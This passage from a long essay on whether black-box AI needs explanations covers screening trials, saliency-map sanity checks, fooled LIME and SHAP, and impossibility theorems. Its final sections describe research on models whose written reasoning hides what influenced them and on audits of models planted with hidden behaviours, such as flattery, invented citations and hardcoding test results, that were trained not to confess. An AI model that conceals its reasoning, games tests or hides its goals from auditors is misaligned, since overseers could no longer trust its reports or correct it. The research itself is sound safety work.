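Durán still denies that anyone could be justified in believing that a man is a criminal on the basis of this network's output. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and Wu and Zhang had no accepted body of knowledge connecting crime with the distance between a person's eyes. His conclusion seems right, but by his own definition the network would be reliable if it went on sorting people correctly, whatever scientists thought of it. It is easier to treat the missing connection as evidence that the network would not go on sorting people correctly, perhaps because it had learned an accidental difference between the two sets of photographs.

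Even without a shortcut, the figures would not carry over to the street. About four in ten of the photographs showed people in the criminal group. Suppose the network classifies 90% of each group correctly, and the police use it on 1,000 passers-by, of whom 10 are wanted. It flags 9 of those 10, but also 99 of the other 990, so the share of flagged people who are wanted is

9 / (9 + 99) = 8%

The network would be exactly as good as before at telling the groups apart, yet it would be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged.

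Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in only one place. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the US, while noting reports that many of IBM's claims were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors. This disagreement gave those hospitals a reason to run their own tests, though it doesn't show whether Watson or the doctors were right.

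Computational reliabilism is less helpful to a hospital deciding whether it has enough evidence. Durán says no single indicator guarantees reliability, and he leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict. The role of explanations is also unclear. Durán and Jongsma say their account does not require transparency, but they later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. The account makes more sense if explanations are treated as one more kind of evidence, useful when available.

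Durán and Jongsma also don't think that reliability settles what a doctor should do. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can say they are putting safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between justified belief and justified action. The gap is real, but being able to read every line of the algorithm would not narrow it.

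### A trial in breast cancer screening

Some of the best evidence for using an opaque system comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Sweden's breast cancer screening programme. Under the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The trial added a neural network that scored each mammogram for risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

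*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women, about half screened with AI support and half with standard reading. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard reading.

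The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers designed the trial to test for "non-inferiority", which here meant ruling out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The top of the confidence interval, an 18% increase, is just inside that margin, so the AI-supported method passed. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

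Screening itself found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. From these figures we can work out the sensitivity of AI-supported screening, the share of all the known cancers that it caught:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Gommers and colleagues report the same figure, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. So the radiologists missed a smaller share of cancers without raising more false alarms, and they did much less reading.

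Supporters of the medicine analogy ask for this kind of evidence, and the trial produced it without anyone having to explain the network. The trial also had an interim safety analysis, as drug trials often do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that this analysis of the first 80,033 participants found no decline in cancer detection.

The benefit of the extra detections is still somewhat uncertain. With AI support, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might not have been found until much later, or might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks they suggest a real benefit, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, notes that no trial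 has yet reported on mortality, and an explanation of the network's scores would not show whether screening with AI prevents more deaths.

The trial also tested radiologists using the software, not the software alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, makes a similar distinction. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

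Other screening programmes can't assume they would get the same result. According to the systematic review, the randomised evidence of higher detection comes from one trial of one system in one country. Across the review's pooled studies of AI reading mammograms on its own, the average AUC was about 0.89, but the predicted range for a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. The review therefore recommends that each programme test the software on its own patients.

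Unlike paracetamol, software also changes from version to version. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on the same mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of cancers detected by screening, up from 87.1%. The proportion hardly changed for interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). The update looks like an improvement, but it would send a different set of women to double reading, and the trial did not test it. A hospital can hardly repeat a trial of 100,000 women for every update, so it has to judge whether the old result still applies.

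Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity matters in medicine insofar as it could prevent a model from working on new patients, or prevent clinicians and machines from making good decisions together. If engineers knew what version 1.7 relied on, they might be able to tell whether version 2.1 relies on it too.

### The surgeon with the better record

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has illustrated the argument for performance with a hypothetical choice between a black box AI surgeon that cures 90% of its patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Out of every 1,000 patients, the AI would cure 100 more, and it seems hard to tell those 100 people that they should have had the surgeon who could explain her decisions.

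A patient choosing between the surgeons should first ask which patients each cure rate is based on. If the human surgeon takes the most difficult cases, she may be the better surgeon despite her lower cure rate. A hospital can deal with this by assigning patients to the surgeons at random, as the MASAI trial did with its two screening methods.

The average can also hide large differences between patients. Suppose the AI cures 97.5% of four patients in every five, but only 60% of the fifth, who has a rarer form of the disease:

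0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 78% + 12% = 90%

The human cures 80% of each group. A patient with the rarer form would therefore do better with the human, although the AI has the better record overall. If the hospital sends those patients to the human and everyone else to the AI, it will cure 780 + 160 = 940 out of 1,000, more than either surgeon would cure alone.

The hospital can discover this by comparing cure rates for the two forms of the disease, without knowing how the AI works. The MASAI researchers made comparisons of this kind. For women with extremely dense breasts, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI support and 60% without (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). This method works less well when a group is small, and it doesn't work at all when nobody has thought to check the group.

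Someone also has to decide what counts as a cure. If it means surviving five years, the AI might reach its 90% by removing far more tissue than the human does. A singer with throat cancer might accept a lower chance of survival for a better chance of keeping her voice. She would learn more by asking what the hospital counts as a cure than by asking how the AI makes its decisions, and the hospital could publish figures for both survival and voice loss.

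### Rare disasters

A cure rate treats all failures alike. Suppose that once in every 1,000 operations the AI does something no human surgeon would do, such as cutting a major artery far from the tumour. This would barely affect its cure rate. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such failures "statistically insignificant but serious errors" and has argued that they should count against an algorithm's reliability however rarely they occur. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) defends reliabilism against this objection.

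Whichever of them is right about the word "reliable", there is a practical difficulty in finding such errors by testing. If the disaster happens once in 1,000 operations on average, the chance of seeing none in a trial of 1,000 operations is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

To be 95% confident that disasters occur in fewer than one in 1,000 operations, the hospital would need about 3,000 operations without one. To show that they occur in fewer than one in 100,000 with the same confidence, it would need about 300,000. A fair comparison would also count human surgeons' rare disasters, but people have a much better idea of what kinds of disasters to expect from them.

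Engineers usually handle such risks with safeguards that work even when the main system fails. Durán discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults led to overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent a software fault from becoming a catastrophe. A physical limit on the dose would have protected patients from unforeseen faults, and engineers could have installed one without understanding the software. It is harder to design such a limit for a surgeon, because the same cut can be right in one operation and fatal in another. An explanation that revealed a dangerous tendency in advance would be very useful there, if anyone could produce one.

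### When two systems disagree

A system's track record covers many cases, but a doctor has to decide about one patient at a time. Some defenders of justification argue that a reason can give her information about that patient that a track record can't.

Suppose that system A is right in 99% of cases and gives no reasons, while system B is right in 80% and gives an argument for each answer. A reports that a patient's lung tumour is malignant, and B reports that it is harmless. Since there are only two possible answers, one system is right and the other is wrong. If their errors are independent, we can compare the two possibilities:

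A right and B wrong: 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198

A wrong and B right: 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008

Chance that A is right: 0.198 / (0.198 + 0.008) = 96%

A doctor who knows only the two records should therefore go with A. (If both systems tend to fail on the same difficult cases, A's lead is even greater, because B will seldom be right when A is wrong.)

Now suppose B points out something the doctor can check, such as an old scan that shows the tumour at the same size. The value of this evidence depends on how much more often such objections hold up when A is wrong than when A is right. If they hold up in 50% of the disagreements in which A is wrong and 1% of those in which A is right, an objection that holds up is 50 times as likely when A is wrong.

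In 10,000 cases, the systems will disagree about 2,060 times. A will be right in 1,980 of these disagreements and wrong in 80. The doctor will find a sound-looking objection in about 20 of the 1,980 and in 40 of the 80, so when she finds one, the chance that A is right is

20 / (20 + 40) = 33%

She should now go with B, even though B has a far worse record, because the reason gives her information that neither record contained. Across all 10,000 cases, the gain is modest but worthwhile. She would make 100 mistakes if she always followed A, but 80 if she overruled it in those 60 cases, because she would correct 40 mistakes and make 20 new ones.

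The result depends heavily on how well she can check B's objections. An objection should change her mind only if it is at least about 25 times likelier when A is wrong than when A is right. B will produce an argument whether or not it is right, and some of its bad arguments will be convincing. If objections seemed to hold up in 10% of the disagreements in which A was right, she would wrongly overrule A 198 times to correct 40 mistakes, and would do better to ignore B. Defenders of justification reply that people find it easier to spot errors in someone else's argument than to construct a sound one, which is why scientists use peer review. That may be so, but a hospital would still have to test whether its doctors can spot the errors in B's arguments.

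The example also supports the need for reasons more than the need for explanations. The old scan is evidence about whether the tumour is malignant, and would be even if B had not used it. The doctor can get reasons without giving up A's accuracy, because the hospital could have another system search for objections to A's answers.

### Robbins's catch

The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks explanations should go to a system's user, but he argues that the user can judge an explanation only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable grounds for the decision. And if people have already worked out those considerations, he says, they don't need machine learning to make the decision.

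Babic and colleagues reply that people can know which considerations matter without knowing how much weight to give each one. A law school might agree to judge applicants only by their college grades and admission test scores, but not know which combination of the two picks out the most talented students. A computer could work that out from past results. This answers Robbins when the list of relevant considerations is short and everyone accepts it. It is less clear whether the reply works for a model that finds a new pattern in photographs of the retina, since nobody has put that pattern on a list of acceptable considerations.

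In posing the catch, Robbins also seems to overlook how people recognise bad reasons. People can see that a patient's car should not affect his chance of a transplant without having a complete theory of organ allocation. Babic and colleagues' readable algorithm, which penalises owners of red sports cars, is also a difficult case for anyone who would rely on testing alone.

Suppose that half of all patients receive a kidney within a year, and the rule lowers this to 45% for owners of red sports cars. An auditor would need records of roughly 800 owners for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If one patient in 500 owns such a car, she would need records of about 400,000 patients, whereas anyone who could read the algorithm would find the rule immediately. The rule hardly affects the system's overall performance, but some patients lose their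 chance of a kidney because of it.

### A double standard?

Defenders of black-box AI often answer that people are opaque too. A doctor may not know what made her suspect a tumour, and her later explanation may be wrong. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject both the assumption that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions and the assumption that medical AI must meet a higher standard of transparency than people ordinarily expect of human decision-makers.

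Babic and colleagues find a similar attitude in the courts. When an American appeals court reviews a trial judge's ruling, it examines the reasons she gave. The appeal judges may suspect that she favours the police because she used to be a prosecutor, but they don't try to find out what really moved her. There are exceptions, such as evidence of a bribe. On this comparison, people who demand to see inside an algorithm want something that courts rarely require of judges, though a trial judge must at least give reasons.

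Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in some situations. One reason for it is that people know roughly how other people go wrong. A radiologist might overlook a tumour because she is tired, but she is unlikely to diagnose disease from a mark that the scanner printed in the corner of the image, as a model might. Another reason is scale, since a prejudiced loan officer affects the applicants who come to her desk, whereas a fault in a model can affect every applicant at every bank that uses it.

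These differences justify stricter standards for algorithms, but those standards don't have to require explanations. A model used to assess a million people leaves a far larger record than any loan officer, so auditors can detect smaller faults in it. They can also rerun the model on the same application with only the postcode changed, which wouldn't work with a loan officer because she would remember the application and might guess why she was seeing it twice.

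## Do explanations show what a system really did?

The most direct way to check an explanation is to change one input and rerun the model, as an auditor might do with a postcode. If the bank tells an applicant that it refused her mainly because of her recent defaults, someone with access to the model can rerun it without the defaults and see what happens to the score. Explanations are supposed to save people this work or suggest checks they had not thought of. They can do so only if they are faithful to what the model did, and researchers have found this hard to establish.

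### Why faithfulness is hard to check

LIME's straight-line approximation can differ from the model it explains. Suppose a bank's model estimates risk as the square of an applicant's ratio of debt to income. An applicant with a ratio of 0.5 has an estimated risk of 0.25, and the line that touches the curve at that point is risk = ratio − 0.25.

| Ratio of debt to income | Risk according to the model | Risk according to the line |
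|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The line works well for an applicant who borrows slightly more. At 0.9 it understates the risk by 0.16, and at 0.1 it gives a negative probability.

We can calculate these errors because we know the model's formula. With a real black box, nobody has a true account of its workings to compare with the explanation, and anyone who did would not need the explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would this change your answer?* that the true causes of a language model's behaviour are usually unknown, so people cannot check an explanation directly. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly: they damage a model and see whether the explanation changes, build a model whose workings they already know, or use the explanation to predict how the model will respond to a changed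 input.

### Explaining a scrambled network

Saliency maps are heatmaps like those that drew attention to the source tags on horse pictures. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several methods of making them. The team replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and continuing until nothing the network had learned was left. After each step they made a new map of the same picture. If a map depends on what the network has learned, it should change a great deal.

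Maps made with the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the output, changed when the team destroyed parts of the network. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses one of the network's last layers. But maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, stayed almost the same however much the team destroyed.

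Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After the team randomised several blocks of layers, the method's maps of a small bird still showed its outline, so an engineer judging by eye might well have accepted them. But the pattern of which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it was no longer related to the original.

In a second experiment, the team trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels. The network could only memorise the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. The team also found that an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network, produced maps very similar to those of the methods that failed. People who see a bird's outline in a map assume that the network recognised the bird.

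The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the randomisation test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. Passing it shows only that a map depends on the network somehow, not that the map is right. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) reports Yona and Greenfeld's finding that the test's result depends on the data, so researchers should not rely on it alone to compare methods.

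These results also affect the evidence from the horse pictures. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, for certain networks, one version of the method that exposed the tags gives the same answer as multiplying each pixel by its gradient. Maps made by that multiplication had the same problem as those from Integrated Gradients. The heatmaps alone would therefore have been much weaker evidence, but the finding about the tags still stands because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing the pictures.

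### A model built to pass inspection

Saliency maps can fail by accident, but a company might also set out to mislead a regulator. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how it could do so. Both methods feed altered records to the model, and many of these look unlike any real person's. Random changes to a loan file might produce, say, a 19-year-old who has spent thirty years in the same job. A program can learn to recognise such records, so the company can combine two models:

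- if the record looks real, use the biased model
- if the record looks altered, use a harmless one

The team tried this on data about 1,000 German loan applicants. Their biased model decided purely by gender, and the harmless one used the loan rate as a percentage of income. Among the applicants held back for testing, LIME ranked the loan rate first for 91%, and SHAP no longer ranked gender first for 85%. On records of American defendants, where the biased model decided purely by race, the trick worked on LIME every time and on SHAP 84% of the time.

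SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless model used two inputs. The disguise then moved race out of first place in SHAP's ranking for only 67% of the defendants. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP's shares must add up, which tends to spread them over several inputs. The combined model that fooled SHAP on the German data also made a different decision from the original biased model for 20% of real applicants, whereas the one that fooled LIME always made the same decision.

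These figures show what a determined company could do, but they are weak evidence of how often the two methods give misleading explanations of ordinary models. An auditor could still catch this company by comparing the refusal rates of men and women, since the model remains biased when it handles real applications.

### When methods disagree

Most people who use explanation methods don't face sabotage, but they may still get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found the methods disagreed. One participant described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

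The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for a number of defendants. The methods disagreed more about a network that sorted news articles by topic. Most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. LIME and SHAP agreed closely about photographs when both worked with large patches of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). For two gradient methods that worked with single pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

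Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things. In the taxi example, one method measures Alice's share of the fare and another measures how much the total would fall without her. The figures differ, but both are correct. A loan officer looking at two different bar charts is unlikely to know that both can be correct. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting charts, in 86% of responses the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

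*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. People would then see fewer conflicting explanations, but agreement is poor evidence that the explanations show what a model really did, since two methods can make the same mistake.

### What the theorems rule out

A refused applicant would often like to know whether a slightly higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP's shares cannot in general answer this. Feature attribution is the general name for methods that give each input a number for its part in the output, and the theorem covers those with two properties. A method is *complete* if its numbers add up as follows:

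sum of the shares = output for this case − average output over a set of comparison cases

It is *linear* if each input's share depends only on that input's own effect whenever a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The difficulty is easiest to see in a model with a single input, income. Completeness requires income's share to be the whole difference between the applicant's score and the average, for example 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Two such models could both give her a risk score of 0.8 and have an average of 0.4, even though a small pay rise would lower her score in one and raise it in the other. Income's share would be 0.4 in both, so she couldn't tell from it whether the pay rise would help or hurt her.

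Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many inputs. Suppose that someone sees only the shares and has to decide which of two ways a model behaves near a particular case. Whatever rule she uses,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

As in cancer screening, sensitivity is how often her rule detects behaviour that is present, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that behaviour is absent. Both are measured on the model where her rule does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so she cannot be sure of doing better than chance.

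The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the comparison cases include some outside the range she is asking about. It also assumes that the models are flexible enough to behave in any specified way near her case while following a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy this second assumption.

Despite the theorem, people who know that a model is linear can recover its behaviour exactly from the shares, and the plain gradient reliably shows the effect of a small enough change. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so SHAP might still be informative about the models that people actually train. To test this, the team trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used several methods to predict how the networks would respond to changes in an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients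 were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. LIME and the gradient did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did so on images.

The shares are calculated correctly, but people misinterpret them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that concluded from shares close to zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trials' results. That conclusion does not follow in general. Changing the input and rerunning the model is more reliable. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. This takes little compute for a small model but could take a lot for a very large one.

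More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof about correlated inputs, which rise and fall together, as income and monthly spending can. It concludes that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs, not that the shares add up to the total. The proof relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same data equally well. If the bank trains its model twice, one version may rely mostly on income and the other mostly on spending. A ranking that is faithful to each version will then change when the bank retrains, while one that stays the same must either misdescribe a version or leave the two inputs unranked. A computer has checked the proof, which is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the definitions, though the definitions themselves can still be questioned.

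*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attribution can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and suggests giving the group a single share. The bank would then tell the applicant that her income and spending together raised her score. This is vaguer than a ranking, but it may be all the bank can truthfully tell her.

### Rudin's alternative

Rudin goes further, arguing that any post hoc explanation simpler than the black box it describes must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the same model. This is her main reason for preferring readable models in high-stakes decisions. A loan officer who reads a points score sees the calculation itself, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it.

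Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. She argues that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables of meaningful facts, such as age, debts or prior arrests. For example, she reports that the list of three rules for predicting arrest is about as accurate as the commercial COMPAS score.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect this result elsewhere. If a great many models fit a set of data almost equally well, there is a fair chance that at least one of them is simple. She therefore sees the abundance of good models, which also makes rankings unstable, as a reason to look for a readable one. In later work, she and her colleagues apply this argument especially to noisy data, where the outcome depends partly on chance. Nobody can predict exactly which borrowers will lose their jobs, for example, so a complicated model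 may add little to a simple one that uses the main facts.

By this argument, simple, accurate models probably exist for many tables of data, but a bank would still have to search for one and compare it with a black box on its own data. Babic and colleagues are doubtful about text, images and very large models, because an equally good simple model can be hard to find and may sometimes not exist. They suggest that the chances depend on whether a few underlying quantities can summarise the data. Five or six facts may summarise a loan application well enough, but a photograph can have a million pixels, none of which means anything by itself, so a short rule about particular pixels would be useless.

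For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. A doctor could see which earlier scan the network treated as similar, but not how it measured the similarity, so part of the black box remains. No one has a comparable interpretable replacement for a large language model.

Post hoc methods seem most dependable for models that people could interpret without them. They recover the behaviour of linear models exactly, but Krishna and colleagues found signs that disagreement between the methods grows as models become more complex.

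### Does written reasoning mention what mattered?

A language model can write out its reasoning, but that reasoning may not be faithful, meaning it may not show what led to the answer. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without an added remark, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model chooses B only when the remark is there, the remark influenced the answer, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, as an example of this method. It found that a model's written reasoning does not always mention what influenced its answer.

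Planting a hint gives researchers a known cause to check an explanation against, but only in a narrow kind of case. Hase and Potts developed a training method to make written reasoning more faithful. It produced a gain of 35 percentage points in tests with hints, but only 2 points on a broader range of benchmark questions.

Karvonen and colleagues studied causes that nobody had planted. They had an AI investigator look through models' responses to real users' prompts, pick out odd behaviour, and edit the prompt to find what caused it. For each edit, they sampled 30 new responses. In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 had to describe a short function that returns random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently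 relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

The team ran most of these tests on models that were not writing out their reasoning. When they applied the method to models that were, they found many behaviours whose cause a reader could not easily predict from the reasoning, and some cases of unfaithful reasoning. So the problem also occurs without planted hints, though individual cases cannot show how common it is.

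Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained each of two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour, and also trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model's predictions about itself were no better than the other model's predictions about it. Training made the models much better at predicting their own behaviour, but the team found no evidence that they did so by using information about their internal states. The result may not hold for larger models. If it does, a model's account of why it gave an answer is about as trustworthy as an account by another model trained on its behaviour.

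Even imperfect reasoning can help people monitor a model for signs of misbehaviour, but monitoring may be getting harder. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor.

### Auditing a model from the inside

Researchers can also look at a network's internal activity. They can test whether this helps by hiding a fault in a model and asking an auditor who does not know what it is to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 language models in *AuditBench*, using an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat each audit many times. They also describe an earlier audit in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

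Each of the 56 models had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations. The team trained the models either on example conversations or on documents that described the behaviour, then trained them not to confess to it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most versions of the audit it also had one tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The team ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

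| What the agent had in addition to chat | Share of audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplied the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

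The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Tools that did use them helped in some audits. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

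One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. By chatting with one version of the model, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable concepts, the agent saw concepts related to regulation, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 of 16. But with two of the tools that did not use the model's internal activity, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

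Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence did not always lead to the right answer. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder detected concepts about the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The honesty tool hindered the agent because it often made models report faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable auditor might have made better use of the same evidence.

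Planted faults may also make the internals look more useful than they are. Karvonen and colleagues gave three tools of this kind to an AI agent that had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. All three had helped in earlier audits of planted faults, but here none improved on reading the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a connection between them. In one tool's output, the team found an explicit statement of a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

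Their explanation is that training a model to have a fault leaves traces of a concept that doesn't belong there. When a model misreads a function because of its variable names, no concept stands out in this way, since the names are already in the prompt. The test let the agent read the model's internal activity but not alter it, so altering it might have helped. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that planted faults also vary in how much tools reveal about them. In audits of models with hidden medical biases, this depended on how well the model had met the team's checks on the planted bias.

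People most need tools that read a model's internal activity when editing the prompt can't settle a question, such as whether the model behaved well because it had recognised a test without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic has used these tools for this purpose in its published reports on two of its models, mostly with caveats about how far to trust the results.

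## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person making the decision. In a bank or a hospital, a system usually makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to follow it. An explanation helps if it leads that person to accept correct advice they would have rejected, or to reject wrong advice they would have accepted. In their review for DARPA, Mueller and colleagues recommend testing the person and the system together, because testing either one alone would not show whether the explanation has this effect.

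Suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications with advice from a system that is right on 80. The bank then adds an explanation to each recommendation.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct advice (out of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Rejects wrong advice (out of 20) | 12 | 4 |
| Follows the advice (out of 100) | 68 | 84 |
| Makes the right decision (out of 100) | 72 | 72 |

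With explanations, the officer follows the advice in 84 cases instead of 68, but she makes the same number of right decisions. She gains eight by accepting more correct advice, then loses as many by accepting more wrong advice. A survey of her trust would still make the explanations look like a success.

Even if her accuracy rose, that would not prove that the explanations had informed her. She would be right 80 times if she followed every recommendation without thinking. When a system is more accurate than its user, anything that makes the user less critical can improve her results, and the bank could get the same improvement by telling her to stop overruling the system. A score above 80 that she could not reach without the explanations would be stronger evidence, because she can beat the system only by rejecting more wrong advice than correct advice.

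Early experiments rarely met that standard. Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, collected studies in which explanations had made people more accurate. These are three of them:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
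| Predicting facts about nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

People did much better with the AI than alone, but the AI would have done better still without them.

### A model that people could read

Rudin's preferred remedy is a model simple enough to read. In four experiments with 3,800 people, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018) tested whether such a model helps its users. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up contributions from an apartment's features. Some had a model with two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), and others had one with eight. Some could see how much each feature added to the price, while for others the model was a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any differences between the groups had to come from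 how the model was presented.

People who saw the readable two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. They would have done better to follow the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

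The team also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People with the readable version could see that figure on the screen, yet they corrected the prediction less than people with the black box did, both in the first experiment and in a second one with lower prices.

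Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude from the later experiments that people had probably done worse with the readable model because its extra detail distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those with readable models then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual apartments to some participants, and for them the disadvantage of the readable model almost disappeared.

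In the pneumonia case, by contrast, researchers found a dangerous fault by reading a model's rule about asthma. They were examining the model before anyone used it, and they knew a good deal of medicine, whereas the people pricing apartments were members of the public working through one case after another. A readable model may help an expert who has time to look for faults but be little help to someone who has to use its output quickly. If so, a bank would gain more by having specialists read the model in advance than by showing its formula to every loan officer.

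### Highlighted words and written arguments

Bansal and colleagues suspected that people in earlier studies had little chance to improve on the AI because it was so much better than they were. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI performed about equally well. In two tasks, people judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was mostly positive or negative. In a third, they answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. For the reviews, the team paid a bonus to anyone who got more than 90% right. The AI was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus just by copying it.

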